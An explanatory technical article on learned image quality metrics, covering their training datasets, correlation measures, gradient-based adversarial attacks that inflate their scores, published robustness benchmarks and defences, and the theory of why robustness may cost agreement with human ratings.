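# Clean accuracy and adversarial robustness in learned image quality metrics

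## What do learned image quality metrics predict, and how are they attacked?

An image quality metric is a function that takes an image and returns a number for how good it looks. Engineers use metrics to compare video codecs, tune restoration software and rank pictures, mostly because asking people is slow and expensive. Older metrics are fixed formulas. PSNR, for example, depends on the average squared difference in pixel values between a processed image and its original. A learned metric is a neural network trained on human judgements, and the good ones match those judgements much better than PSNR does. However, someone who knows the network can compute a faint change to an image that raises its score while the picture looks the same or slightly worse, a weakness that PSNR mostly lacks. Researchers have built defences against such changes, but these often lower the metric's clean accuracy,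 which is its agreement with human judgements on unattacked images.

### From ratings to a trained metric

A full-reference metric compares a distorted image with its undistorted original. This suits codecs and restoration, where the developer has the original. A no-reference metric scores an image without its original, which is the only option for a photo uploaded from a phone. No-reference metrics are probably also easier to attack. According to *Robustness as Architecture* (2025), an attacker can exploit the lack of an original for comparison.

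Both types learn from human ratings. Several viewers rate an image, usually on a five-step scale from bad to excellent, and the average is the image's mean opinion score (MOS). In *KonIQ-10k*, Hosu, Lin and colleagues (2019) collected ratings from 1,459 crowd workers for 10,073 photographs, with 120 ratings per photograph.

Other dataset builders ask for choices between images. Gu, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *PIPAL*, gathered 1.13 million such choices and turned them into scores with the Elo system from chess. Every image starts at 1400. If images A and B stand at R_A and R_B, the expected probability that a viewer prefers A is

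P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

After each choice, A's score changes by 16 × (S − P), where S is 1 if the viewer chose A and 0 otherwise. If an image with a score of 1500 is compared with one at 1600, P ≈ 0.36, so being chosen raises its score to about 1510. The scores settle after many choices, and PIPAL uses the average of the last few values as the MOS, rather than an average of viewers' ratings.

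Developers often start with a network that already recognises objects, give it a new final part that outputs a single number, and adjust the weights in small steps until that number is close to the MOS of the training images. The exact target varies. *BiRQA* (Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2026) trains a full-reference metric by minimising 0.7 times the squared error against MOS, minus 0.3 times the linear correlation with it. Each adjustment uses the gradient, which is the derivative of the error with respect to every weight. An attacker can use the same method but differentiate with respect to the pixels instead.

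Research on attacks and defences repeatedly uses five datasets. The figures for the first three come from Hosu and colleagues, and those for PIPAL and BAPPS come from Gu and colleagues.

| Dataset | Images | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|
| KonIQ-10k | 10,073 web photographs with natural defects | 120 ratings per image |
| LIVE Challenge (also "CLIVE") | 1,169 photographs from mobile cameras | 175 ratings per image |
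| KADID-10k | 10,125 images: 81 originals under 25 types of artificial distortion | 30 ratings per image |
| PIPAL | 29,000 images from 250 originals, including the output of restoration algorithms | 1.13 million choices, converted to MOS |
| BAPPS | 375,400 distorted patches from 187,700 originals | 484,300 choices between two distorted versions |

### Measures of agreement

SROCC, the Spearman rank correlation, compares the order in which the metric ranks a set of images with the order by MOS. A value of 1 means the same ranking, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. For n images without ties,

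SROCC = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between an image's two ranks. Take five invented images, with both MOS and metric on a scale of 0 to 100. An attacker then inflates the score of the worst one, image A.

| Image | MOS | Rank by MOS | Score | Rank by score | Score after attack | Rank after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1 | 28 | 2 | 90 | 5 |
| B | 35 | 2 | 24 | 1 | 24 | 1 |
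| C | 50 | 3 | 55 | 3 | 55 | 2 |
| D | 65 | 4 | 61 | 4 | 61 | 3 |
| E | 80 | 5 | 83 | 5 | 83 | 4 |

Before the attack, the metric swaps A and B, so Σd² = 1 + 1 = 2 and SROCC = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The attack inflates only A's score, which leaves A four places too high and each of the other four one place too low, so Σd² = 16 + 4 = 20 and SROCC = 1 − 120/120 = 0.

PLCC, the Pearson correlation, measures how closely the scores and the MOS fit a straight line, so it depends on the distances between scores as well as their order. In the example it falls from 0.95 to 0.14. Neither SROCC nor PLCC changes when every score shifts by the same amount. If the attacker had added 30 points to all five scores, SROCC would still be 0.9 and PLCC 0.95, even though every score would be wrong. Studies of attacks therefore usually also report how much the scores change.

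BAPPS requires a different measure because its viewers only chose which of two distorted images was closer to the original. Two-alternative accuracy (2AFC) scores a metric by the share of viewers whose choice matches its ranking. If four out of five viewers chose the left image, a metric that rates the left image closer scores 0.8, and one that rates the right image closer scores 0.2. No metric can score 1 across the dataset because viewers sometimes disagree.

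### How an attack works

Write f for the metric and x for the image, as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ that makes f(x + δ) as large as possible while no pixel value changes by more than ε. This limit is the perturbation budget. At the common setting of 8/255, a pixel value of 120 on the usual 0–255 scale can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. (Some attacks use another limit, such as the number of pixels they may touch, and some push scores down.)

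The simplest method takes one step. The gradient of f has an entry g_i for every pixel value, which gives the rate at which the score rises as that value rises. For small changes f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Σ g_i δ_i, and the sum is largest when every δ_i uses its full budget in the direction of g_i:

δ = ε · sign(∇f(x)).

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes each pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the score. The predicted gain is ε Σ|g_i|, where g_i is the gradient of the score with respect to value i. A colour image of 512 × 384 pixels has 589,824 values, so changes that are each too small to notice can add up to a large change in score.

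The straight-line approximation gets worse as the step gets longer, so iterated attacks such as I-FGSM take many small steps. After each one, they recompute the gradient and clip any pixel change that exceeds the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same from a random starting point. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that the attacker computes in advance and adds to every image.

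All gradient methods, at least in their basic form, need the network's weights, which is called white-box access. An attacker with black-box access sees only scores, and can either query the metric repeatedly or compute the perturbation on other metrics and hope that it transfers. *SEGA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the query approach takes nearly 10,000 queries per image, and proposes a transfer attack instead. The attack averages the gradients of three known metrics, each over ten noisy copies of the image, and takes a single signed step of 0.03, a little under 8/255. On KonIQ-10k, this moved the scores of DBCNN, a no-reference metric whose gradients the attack never used, by an average of 14.1 points out of 100, but moved those of LinearityIQA by only 5.2. Keeping the weights secret therefore helps, but how much depends heavily on the metric.

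Attacks on a defended metric can be non-adaptive or adaptive. A non-adaptive attacker computes the perturbation against the metric without the defence, while an adaptive attacker knows the defence and accounts for it in the computation. Suppose the defender mirrors every image before scoring it. This will spoil many non-adaptive perturbations, because they were computed for unmirrored images. An adaptive attacker instead maximises the score of the mirrored image.

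### Who gains from an inflated score

Developers who compete on public benchmarks have a motive to inflate their metric scores. In *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics*, a 2024 conference paper from Moscow State University (MSU), Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues note that some super-resolution benchmarks kept the learned metric LPIPS as their main measure after researchers had shown it to be vulnerable. They also cite a 2021 comparison of video codecs in which the codecs that scored highest on VMAF, a learned video metric, differed from those viewers rated highest. Developers of image generators now have the same incentive, because some leaderboards use multimodal language models to judge how well a picture matches its prompt. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, found that small perturbations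 inflate those judges' scores too.

Image search is another target. Microsoft reported in 2013 that Bing used image quality as one of the features for ranking image results, so an uploader who raised an image's quality score might get it ranked higher. Liu and colleagues similarly warn that recommendation systems could be made to promote poor images.

Tuning a codec or restoration model to a metric can also exploit the metric's blind spots, even when nobody intends to deceive. The open-source video encoder libaom has an option that raises VMAF with sharpening filters, which can make the video look worse. Training a restoration network to improve LPIPS tends to brighten its output. Gu and colleagues observed in 2020 that the super-resolution models ESRGAN and RankSRGAN did well on a popular no-reference index but still produced obvious artefacts.

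The evidence for this unintended inflation is firmer than the evidence for cheating. A gap between a VMAF ranking and a viewers' ranking can come from ordinary tuning as easily as from crafted noise, and Antsiferova and colleagues name no contestant who submitted crafted noise. Contestants do have a motive to cheat, though, and the attack requires few resources.

### How far undefended metrics move

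The MSU robustness benchmark, which the same paper introduced, is the broadest test of metrics without any defence. Antsiferova and colleagues ran nine score-raising attacks on 15 no-reference metrics (13 for images and two for video), using their published weights. To make the metrics comparable, they rescaled the scores so that unattacked images span 0 to 1 and mapped all metrics to a common distribution. The median metric, KonCept512, gained 0.33, which means that its score for a typical image rose by about a third of the range for unattacked images.

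The table shows seven of the metrics. The two right-hand columns give a signed distance between the score distributions before and after the attack, which is positive when scores rise.

| Metric | Mean gain, all nine attacks | Shift under one-step FGSM | Shift under iterated I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.40 |
| NIMA | 0.17 | 0.26 | 1.20 |
| HyperIQA | 0.23 | −0.41 | 1.37 |
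| CLIP-IQA | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| KonCept512 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 1.25 |
| Linearity | 0.68 | −0.22 | 1.28 |
| FPR | 2.59 | 0.68 | 3.34 |

Iteration makes the attack much more effective. I-FGSM beat FGSM on all 15 metrics, and on HyperIQA and Linearity, FGSM's single step lowered the scores it was meant to raise. A metric that resists FGSM may therefore still be vulnerable to iterative attacks.

A metric's largest gain under any single attack is probably a better guide to its robustness than its mean gain, because a real attacker would use whichever attack works best. MANIQA has the smallest mean gain, and Antsiferova and colleagues list it among the metrics with high resistance, but it ranks only twelfth of the 15 under I-FGSM. Its mean is low in large part because the universal perturbations slightly lowered its scores.

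The benchmark's public leaderboard (MSU, 2023) gained 23 metrics in September 2024, including full-reference ones, and now covers more than 40.

The amount by which an attack raises a metric's score does not directly show how much agreement with people the metric loses. *Guardians of Image Quality* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2024), a companion benchmark of defences, is more useful here because it measured SROCC between metric scores and MOS on 1,000 KonIQ-10k images. Averaged over seven undefended no-reference metrics and 14 attacks, SROCC fell from 0.748 to 0.453, but results varied widely between metrics and attacks.

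Newer results for full-reference metrics are worse, at least under strong white-box attacks. In the BiRQA paper of February 2026, Gushchin and colleagues attacked three undefended metrics on KADID-10k with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The last column gives results for AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks.

| Undefended metric | Clean SROCC | SROCC under FGSM | SROCC under AutoAttack |
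|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.893 | 0.542 | 0.239 |
| TOPIQ | 0.938 | 0.524 | 0.269 |
| BiRQA | 0.954 | 0.568 | 0.350 |

Having the original image for comparison does not protect a metric from these attacks. The drops in SROCC also mean that the attacks raise some images' scores much more than others, since shifting every score by the same amount would not change SROCC.

### Families of defence

Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2025) extended their benchmark to nine metrics and 30 defences. They classify 17 of the defences as purification, seven as adversarial training and six as certified.

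- Purification processes the input image, for instance with JPEG compression or blurring, to remove a perturbation before the metric sees it.
- Adversarial training fits the metric to perturbed images that the developer generates against it as it learns, which requires some decision about the right score for such an image.
- Gradient-norm regularisation, the method of Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on No-Reference Image Quality Models*, adds a training penalty on the size of the gradient, because that size sets how far a small step can move the score.
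- Architectural defences change the network itself, and *Robustness as Architecture* combines orthogonalised layers with pruning and fine-tuning.
- Certified defences come with a proved limit on how far a bounded perturbation can move the output, usually because the metric scores many noisy copies of the image and reports their median or a majority vote.

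## Why might robustness cost agreement with human scores?

Researchers have two main explanations for why defences lower clean accuracy. The first is that some image features that help to predict human scores are easy for an attacker to alter, so a metric that stops using them becomes more robust but less accurate. If so, the loss of accuracy is permanent. The second is that an accurate and robust metric exists, but developers fail to find it because they have too few rated images or train badly. In that case, the loss should shrink as data and training improve. Both explanations come from work on image classifiers, which sort images into categories, so they may not apply to metrics that output a continuous score.

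### How small sensitivities add up

To a first approximation, no perturbation within the budget raises the score by more than the FGSM step, which gains about ε Σ|g_i|. Reversing all its signs gives an equally large fall. Hence

max |f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≈ ε ‖∇f(x)‖₁,

where the ℓ1 norm ‖∇f(x)‖₁ is the sum of all the |g_i|. This is the result that Liu and colleagues use to justify gradient-norm regularisation.

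Suppose that changing any one of the 589,824 values in a 512 × 384 colour image by one grey level moves the score by 0.00001 points on a 100-point scale. An attacker who can change every value by up to 2 grey levels can then move the score by 589,824 × 0.00001 × 2 ≈ 12 points. If every value instead goes up or down by 2 levels at random, the effects mostly cancel out, and the typical shift is √589,824 × 0.00001 × 2 ≈ 0.015 points, which is 768 times smaller. A metric can therefore be very stable under random noise and still be easy to attack.

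This also suggests why a weaker robustness goal reduces clean accuracy less. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes "probabilistic robustness", which tolerates a small proportion of successful perturbations, and reports that this eases the trade-off in theory and in practice. Probabilistic robustness is less useful against an attacker who computes the worst perturbation, since that perturbation may be among those tolerated.

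A developer cannot reduce the gradient to zero everywhere, because the metric would then give every image the same score. Halving all the scores halves the gradient norm but also the score differences between images, so an attacker can disturb the ranking as easily as before.

Quality metrics can't be as insensitive to small pixel changes as classifiers, because they must respond to faint noise and blur. For example, a photograph might have a MOS of 80, and a grainy copy a MOS of 60, with no pixel value differing by more than 10 grey levels. If the original is blended into the copy in five equal steps, no step changes any pixel value by more than 2 levels. A metric that scores both images correctly must drop 20 points over the five steps, so at least one step lowers the score by 4 points or more. A classifier can give the same label to both images and to every blend between them. A quality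 metric therefore needs some sensitivity to small changes, although 4 points is still much less than 12.

### The case that the trade-off is inherent

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple classification task in which no model can be both very accurate and robust. The label is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Many weak features are each random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean shifted very slightly towards the label.

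With 10,000 weak features and a shift of 0.03, each feature alone is nearly useless, but averaging them cuts the noise to 0.01. The average is then centered three standard deviations on the correct side of zero and gives the right label more than 99% of the time. But an attacker who moves every weak feature by 0.06 shifts the average from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side, and accuracy falls below 1%. The same attack cannot flip the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without it.

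Tsipras and colleagues prove that every classifier for this task must trade clean accuracy against robustness. If its error rate on unattacked inputs is e, its accuracy under attack is at most 19e. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% accuracy under attack. More training data would not raise this limit, since it comes from the task itself.

A similar calculation works for quality scores. Suppose that MOS is the sum of two independent components with variances 0.8 and 0.2, and that a network can measure the second only through fragile cues. A metric that uses both has a PLCC of 1. If a defence makes it ignore the second, its covariance with MOS is 0.8 and the standard deviations are √0.8 and 1, so

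PLCC = 0.8 / √0.8 = √0.8 ≈ 0.894.

Partly reducing a metric's reliance on the fragile component lowers PLCC much less than removing the component entirely. If the metric gives the component a weight w instead of 1, PLCC = (0.8 + 0.2w) / √(0.8 + 0.2w²), which is 0.976 for w = 0.5. Halving the attacker's influence through that component therefore lowers PLCC by 0.024, and removing the other half lowers it by a further 0.082. A small drop in clean PLCC does not show that a metric has stopped relying on fragile cues.

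The example only works if the fragile cue is a proxy for something viewers see. A faint compression pattern might be such a proxy if it usually comes with visible damage elsewhere in the picture. If viewers judged by the cue itself, altering it would change their ratings, and the metric's score should change too.

Experiments on classifiers partly fit this account. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 image classifiers and found that smaller perturbations could fool the more accurate ones. It suggests this is because telling similar dog breeds apart takes sensitivity to fine detail, which an attacker can exploit. A quality metric needs that kind of sensitivity for nearly every image.

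*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still lists inherent conflict and fragile features among the explanations for the trade-off. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) gives a similar proof for another classification task. It shows that, except in one special case, adversarial training with any budget above zero lowers clean accuracy by a fixed amount, even with unlimited data.

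### The case that better data or training would remove it

These proofs concern invented tasks, and real images may be different. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) show in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that if images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and also perfectly robust to changes smaller than r. An image that an attacker moves by less than r is still closer to its own class than to any other, so a classifier that picks the nearest class labels it correctly.

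Yang and colleagues checked this condition on four datasets, measuring distance by the largest change in any pixel value. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the closest two training images with different labels are 0.212 apart, while the usual attack budget is 0.031. In SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the smallest distance is 0.094 once three faulty examples out of 73,257 are removed. Both distances are well over twice the budget. The classes in Tsipras and colleagues' task overlap because its noise is unbounded, so Yang and colleagues conclude that the task is a poor model of image datasets.

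Knowing that such a classifier exists does not provide a way to train it, because the construction needs the distance from an image to every possible member of each class. Yang and colleagues attributed the accuracy lost in practice to poor generalisation. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of the training images correctly but only 83.5% of the test images, compared with 93.8% of test images for ordinary training. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised one robust method's accuracy on unattacked SVHN images from 92.4% to 95.2% and also made it more robust. On CIFAR-10, the best robust result was still only 86.4%, so most of the gap remained.

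*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) is more directly relevant to quality metrics because its theory deals with continuous targets. The paper shows that training on extra, correctly scored examples can make a model worse even when the true scoring rule is linear, noise-free and completely robust.

A simplified version of their example has two independent features, a and b, and a true score equal to a. The training data carry no information about either feature, so a method that chooses the smallest weights that fit the data sets both to 0. If we add one training example with a = b = 1 and the correct score of 1, the method sets both weights to 0.5. The weight on a is now closer to its correct value of 1, but the weight on b has moved away from its correct value of 0. If a has a variance of 1 across ordinary images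 and b has a variance of 9, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 2.5. With enough varied examples, both weights would be correct and the added error would disappear.

Raghunathan and colleagues' remedy, robust self-training, needs extra images but no extra human labels. An ordinary model labels the new images, and the developer trains a robust model on both the old and new images. They prove that this never increases the clean error in the linear setting, and they tested it on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images and a budget of 8/255.

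| Training method | Accuracy on unattacked images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, with robust self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |

Self-training recovered 4.5 of the 7.9 points lost and also improved robustness. This is good evidence that much of the loss comes from a shortage of data, but the remaining 3.4 points could come from either cause.

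The two sides also report opposite effects of dataset size. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on handwritten digits, but reduced it when there were many. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank as the training set grew. These findings may be compatible. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a proof by Min and colleagues (2020) that, under weak attacks, the loss can first grow with the amount of data and then shrink to nothing. Under attacks strong enough to change the correct answer, this loss remains.

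Models may also be too simple to be both robust and accurate, a suggestion that *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) attributes to Nakkiran. Raghunathan and colleagues doubt this, because deep networks are flexible enough to memorise even random labels.

### Does the separation argument work for continuous scores?

No gap separates images with different correct quality scores. Images with a mean opinion score (MOS) of 60 and 61 have different correct answers, and a gradual blend from a sharp image to a blurred one passes through every score in between. But a metric hardly needs such a gap, because an error of one point does little harm.

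Peng and Yang (2024), in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*, derived the error that replaces the gap. Suppose the true score of every image is known, and the metric receives an image that an attacker may have changed by up to ε. The original could be any image within ε of the one received. If the true scores of those images range from 58 to 66, the midpoint, 62, minimizes the worst-case error, because it is wrong by at most 4. In general, the smallest possible worst-case error is half the largest range of true scores within ε of any image. If the true score never changes by more than L points per grey level, this error is at most Lε. With 2 points per grey level, as in the grain example, and an ε of 2 grey levels, that is 4 points.

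The error on unattacked images is no larger than this, and it can be zero. The midpoint equals the true score where quality rises as steadily in one direction as it falls in the other. Any change to a flawless image lowers its quality, so the midpoint is too low, by 2 points in the same example. Errors of this size would change the ranking of images with similar scores but probably not much else.

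The separation argument therefore holds in a weaker form. An accurate and fairly robust metric exists as long as human opinion changes slowly with pixel values. This seems likely for small perturbations, since viewers can barely see them, but Peng and Yang did not study image ratings, and opinion could change quickly for some kinds of distortion.

Finding that metric is harder. Peng and Yang show that a developer can take a trained metric and report the midpoint of its highest and lowest scores within the budget. The resulting worst-case error is at most the trained metric's own worst-case error plus the unavoidable part. However, the trained metric's worst-case error is measured over all possible images, and a high SROCC on a test set doesn't guarantee that it is small. Without further assumptions, training would also take far more data than anyone could collect. If we know only a limit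 on the slope of a function of d inputs, the error of the best estimate from n examples falls roughly as n^(−1/(d+2)), so halving it takes about 2^(d+2) times as much data, and here d is 589,824. Natural images are far more regular than arbitrary arrays of pixels, which must help a great deal, but KonIQ-10k has only 10,073 of them.

Peng and Yang (2025) studied average rather than worst-case error over images in a follow-up, *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*. They found a critical attack size below which the best achievable error is of the same order as without an attack, and above which it grows significantly. The critical size shrinks as the training set grows, so an attack size that hardly matters next to a crude metric's errors can matter a lot for a good metric.

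### What linear models add

Linear regression allows exact answers, though it is too simple to describe a neural network. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) studies independent features and an attacker whose perturbations have limited Euclidean length. It finds a trade-off even with unlimited data. However, the best robust model in this setting is the true model with all its weights divided by the same number. This increases the squared error but leaves PLCC and SROCC unchanged, so a quality metric judged by correlation would lose nothing. It would also gain little robustness, because the spread of its scores and the effect of the attack shrink by the same factor.

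A limit on each pixel value has different consequences. *Robust Linear Regression* (Dohmatob and Scetbon, 2023) covers any such limit and any correlation between features. With a per-value limit, the damage depends on the sum of the absolute weights, which for a linear model is again the gradient's ℓ1 norm. Many tiny weights can together add a lot to this sum but very little to accuracy.

One of their examples has weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. For 589,824 independent features of equal variance, these weights add up to 13.9. Keeping only the 100 largest reduces the sum to 5.2, which cuts the largest possible shift in the score by 63%, and the scores still correlate at 0.997 with those of the full model. If all the weights were equal, cutting the shift by 63% would mean dropping 63% of the features, and the correlation would fall to 0.61. How much accuracy these models lose by becoming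 more robust therefore depends mainly on how much of the useful information is spread over many weak features. Dohmatob and Scetbon prove that, for Euclidean attacks, accurate models are also robust if the true weights fall off quickly enough, and that accuracy and robustness conflict otherwise.

### What each explanation predicts

The argument that robustness to small perturbations must greatly reduce agreement with human scores looks weak for quality metrics. These metrics are meant to predict viewers' opinions, which don't change when viewers can't see the perturbation. Reliance on cues that small perturbations easily disrupt may still explain why today's networks lose accuracy when they are made robust, since a network trained on a few thousand rated images will use whatever predicts the ratings.

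| Experiment | If fragile cues are the cause | If limited data or training is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Train on more rated images | The clean loss persists or grows | The clean loss eventually shrinks towards zero |
| Add unrated images, scored by an undefended metric | Little change | The clean loss shrinks |
| Compare training and test images | The defended metric fits both less well | It fits the training images well and the test images less well |
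| Score faint noise and blur separately | The loss is concentrated there | The loss is spread more evenly |

Many existing results fit both explanations. When Liu and colleagues increased the weight of their gradient penalty, clean SROCC tended to fall for all four metrics they tested. In the BiRQA paper, however, Gushchin and colleagues report that an adversarially trained version of their metric had the highest SROCC on KADID-10k at every attack budget from 0 (unattacked images) to 10/255. That counts against an unavoidable loss on this dataset. But KADID-10k contains only 81 original images, and Tsipras and colleagues also expect adversarial training to help when data are scarce. Repeating the comparison with training sets of several sizes would be more informative.

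## What is the right human score for a perturbed image?

When adversarially training a quality metric, the developer has to decide what score to give each perturbed image. Choosing the label for a classifier is easy, because a photograph of a cat with noise added is still a photograph of a cat. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop* that the usual attacks on classifiers leave the right answer unchanged even when people can see the perturbation. But viewers who can see the noise will probably rate the photograph's quality lower, which would make the original's MOS too high for the perturbed copy.

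This label shift changes the size of a metric's error. Suppose a photograph has a MOS of 60, an attack raises a metric's score for it from 60 to 75, and the added noise lowers its true quality to 50. The metric then overrates the attacked image by 25 points, although its score rose by only 15. Another metric whose score stays at 60 looks perfectly robust, but it overrates the attacked image by 10 points.

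Wrong labels may also explain part of the loss of clean accuracy, separately from fragile cues and scarce data. Suppose that naturally grainy photographs have a MOS of 50, and that the developer adds an equal number of attacked photographs that the network barely distinguishes from them but that keep their old MOS of 60. Predicting 55 for both groups minimizes the squared error, so the trained metric overrates natural grain by 5 points, even though viewers dislike it. The size of this effect depends on how similarly the network represents adversarial and natural noise, which probably varies between metrics.

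### How visible is each budget?

If every pixel value moves by the full ε, the average squared difference is ε². With ε in grey levels,

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255/ε),

so each doubling of the budget lowers PSNR by 6 dB. This is the worst case. FGSM comes close to it, falling short only where a pixel is already near black or white. Iterated attacks can leave many pixels below the limit. If their changes were spread evenly between −ε and ε, PSNR would be 4.8 dB higher.

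PSNR takes no account of where the noise falls. SSIM, another fixed formula, compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. For noise that averages zero and has no relation to the picture, SSIM in a small patch is

SSIM = (2σ² + 58.5) / (2σ² + ε² + 58.5),

where σ is the standard deviation of the original pixel values in the patch and 58.5 is a standard constant for 8-bit images. The table gives the results for a perfectly flat patch, such as clear sky, and for a textured patch with σ = 20, such as foliage.

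| Budget | PSNR at full ε | SSIM, flat patch | SSIM, textured patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 42.1 dB | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 4/255 | 36.1 dB | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| 8/255 | 30.1 dB | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| 10/255 | 28.1 dB | 0.37 | 0.90 |

As measured by SSIM, the same budget therefore does far more damage to a flat patch than to a textured one. People also find noise harder to see in texture, and some attacks exploit this by concentrating the perturbation there. A budget in grey levels doesn't determine whether a perturbation is visible, because visibility also depends on the picture, the noise pattern and the viewing conditions. Zhang and colleagues call predicting the visibility threshold an open research problem.

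The paper gives one clear example at 8/255, where an attack on BRISQUE, an older no-reference metric based on hand-designed image statistics, produced visible "mosquito" noise. A budget of 8/255 is common in research on defences, so many of the images in that research may look worse than their originals.

A fixed budget also tends to make attacks more visible than they need to be. An attacker maximising the score gains nothing by using less than the full budget, so the perturbation tends to use all of it.

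### What viewers notice

Zhang and colleagues designed an attack that trades the change in score against visibility, and then asked people which of the results they could see. The attack maximises

λ (f(x) − MOS)² − D(x, x₀),

where x₀ is the original, D is a full-reference measure of the difference between the two images, and λ sets how much visible damage the attacker will accept. They attacked four no-reference metrics, used four versions of D, and started from 12 images that already had compression artefacts, blur or noise. With 32 values of λ for each combination, this gave 6,144 perturbed images.

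Fifteen people judged whether perturbed images looked different from their originals. In each trial they saw the two images for one second each, with a half-second grey screen in between. An image counted as unnoticed if viewers judged it the same as the original 75% of the time. For each combination of metric, D and original, Zhang and colleagues kept the unnoticed image with the largest change in score, which left 192 counterexamples.

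For each attack, they then computed SROCC over 24 images, the 12 originals and their 12 counterexamples. All four metrics had an SROCC of about 0.9 or higher before the attack and at most 0.24 after it. UNIQUE, a deep network trained on six rated datasets, fell from 0.93 to between −0.10 and −0.18. The old MOS is a reasonable label for the attacked images because viewers mostly couldn't tell them from the originals. This result is probably the best evidence that the weakness of learned metrics is not just an effect of label shift. However, the figures aren't comparable with an SROCC computed on attacked images alone, since half of the images were unattacked.

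The other metrics' scores also suggest that the old MOS still applied to the perturbed images. When Zhang and colleagues gave each metric the counterexamples made for the other three, SROCC stayed above 0.8 in 43 of 48 cases. If the perturbations had seriously changed how the images ranked in quality, the other metrics would probably have disagreed with the old MOS more often. But the 12 originals covered a wide range of quality, so this check would miss small shifts.

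Nearly all the pixel changes in the counterexamples were below 4/255. Changes of that size can therefore escape notice, but they may not always do so, because the attack was designed to hide them. The real threshold may be lower for careful viewers, for three reasons. People who look for longer than a second may see more. Some viewers answer "different" only when they are sure. And picking the largest score change among up to 32 candidates favours images whose noise viewers happened to miss.

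A change is easier to spot between two consecutive images than in one image alone. Someone who rates a single photograph never sees the original, so a perturbation that is visible side by side might not lower the MOS at all. Zhang and colleagues note that when an image is already badly blurred or compressed, it is hard to tell whether a perturbation makes it any worse. They add that viewers may not regard a visible change as a distortion, for example if it enhances the image. In that case, the correct score could rise.

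More human data now exist. The 2025 version of the defence benchmark by Gushchin and colleagues includes a subjective study with more than 60,000 votes. But the 2024 version had already produced over 215,000 attacked images, so the votes can only cover a sample. At KonIQ-10k's rate of 120 ratings per photograph, 60,000 votes would be enough for 500 images. We also can't work out how far MOS falls at each budget from the number of votes alone.

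In the 2024 version, Gushchin and colleagues scored purified images with a formula, SSIM plus PSNR divided by 40, instead of asking viewers. Undefended attacked images averaged 1.93 on this scale. Since SSIM cannot exceed 1, their average PSNR must have been at least 37 dB, which corresponds to changing every pixel by about 3.5 grey levels. This suggests that the perturbations were fairly faint on the whole, although the average includes attacks that alter only a few pixels and so have a very high PSNR.

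The formula is a poor substitute for human scores when a defence changes the image's geometry. Mirroring an image lowers its score to 0.55, even though a mirrored photograph usually looks just as good. Gushchin and colleagues acknowledge that the formula doesn't properly reflect visual differences after flipping, cropping or rotation.

Attacks that don't limit the change to each pixel are even harder to label. The benchmark includes one that recolours the image and another that inserts a visible patch. A recoloured photograph may look natural, and viewers might like it more or less than the original. Fazlija (2025) proposes Scooter, a framework for human studies of such images, with guidance on study design and the statistics of subjective judgements. Scooter is meant to test whether people notice the modification, so a developer who needs a target score would still have to collect quality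 ratings.

### How developers label attacked images

Without ratings, a developer can keep the old MOS, lower it by some rule, or use only the order of the images.

Liu and colleagues give a perturbed image the same MOS as the original. They assume that a perturbation within the tolerance of the human eye doesn't change the rating. In their 2024 experiments, they set the strength of each attack so that most attacked images had an SSIM above 0.9. Their gradient penalty relies on the same assumption during training, because it pushes the scores of nearly identical images closer together.

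Restricting attacks this way is sensible, but an SSIM of 0.9 doesn't guarantee that the noise is invisible. By the calculation above, a textured patch stays above 0.9 even at 8/255, while a flat patch falls below it at 4/255. An image that is mostly texture with a small area of sky could therefore pass the test with obvious noise in the sky. Zhang and colleagues note more generally that two images at the same distance from an original, as measured by a full-reference metric, can differ drastically in quality. Also, only "most" of the attacked images meet the 0.9 threshold, so some fall below it.

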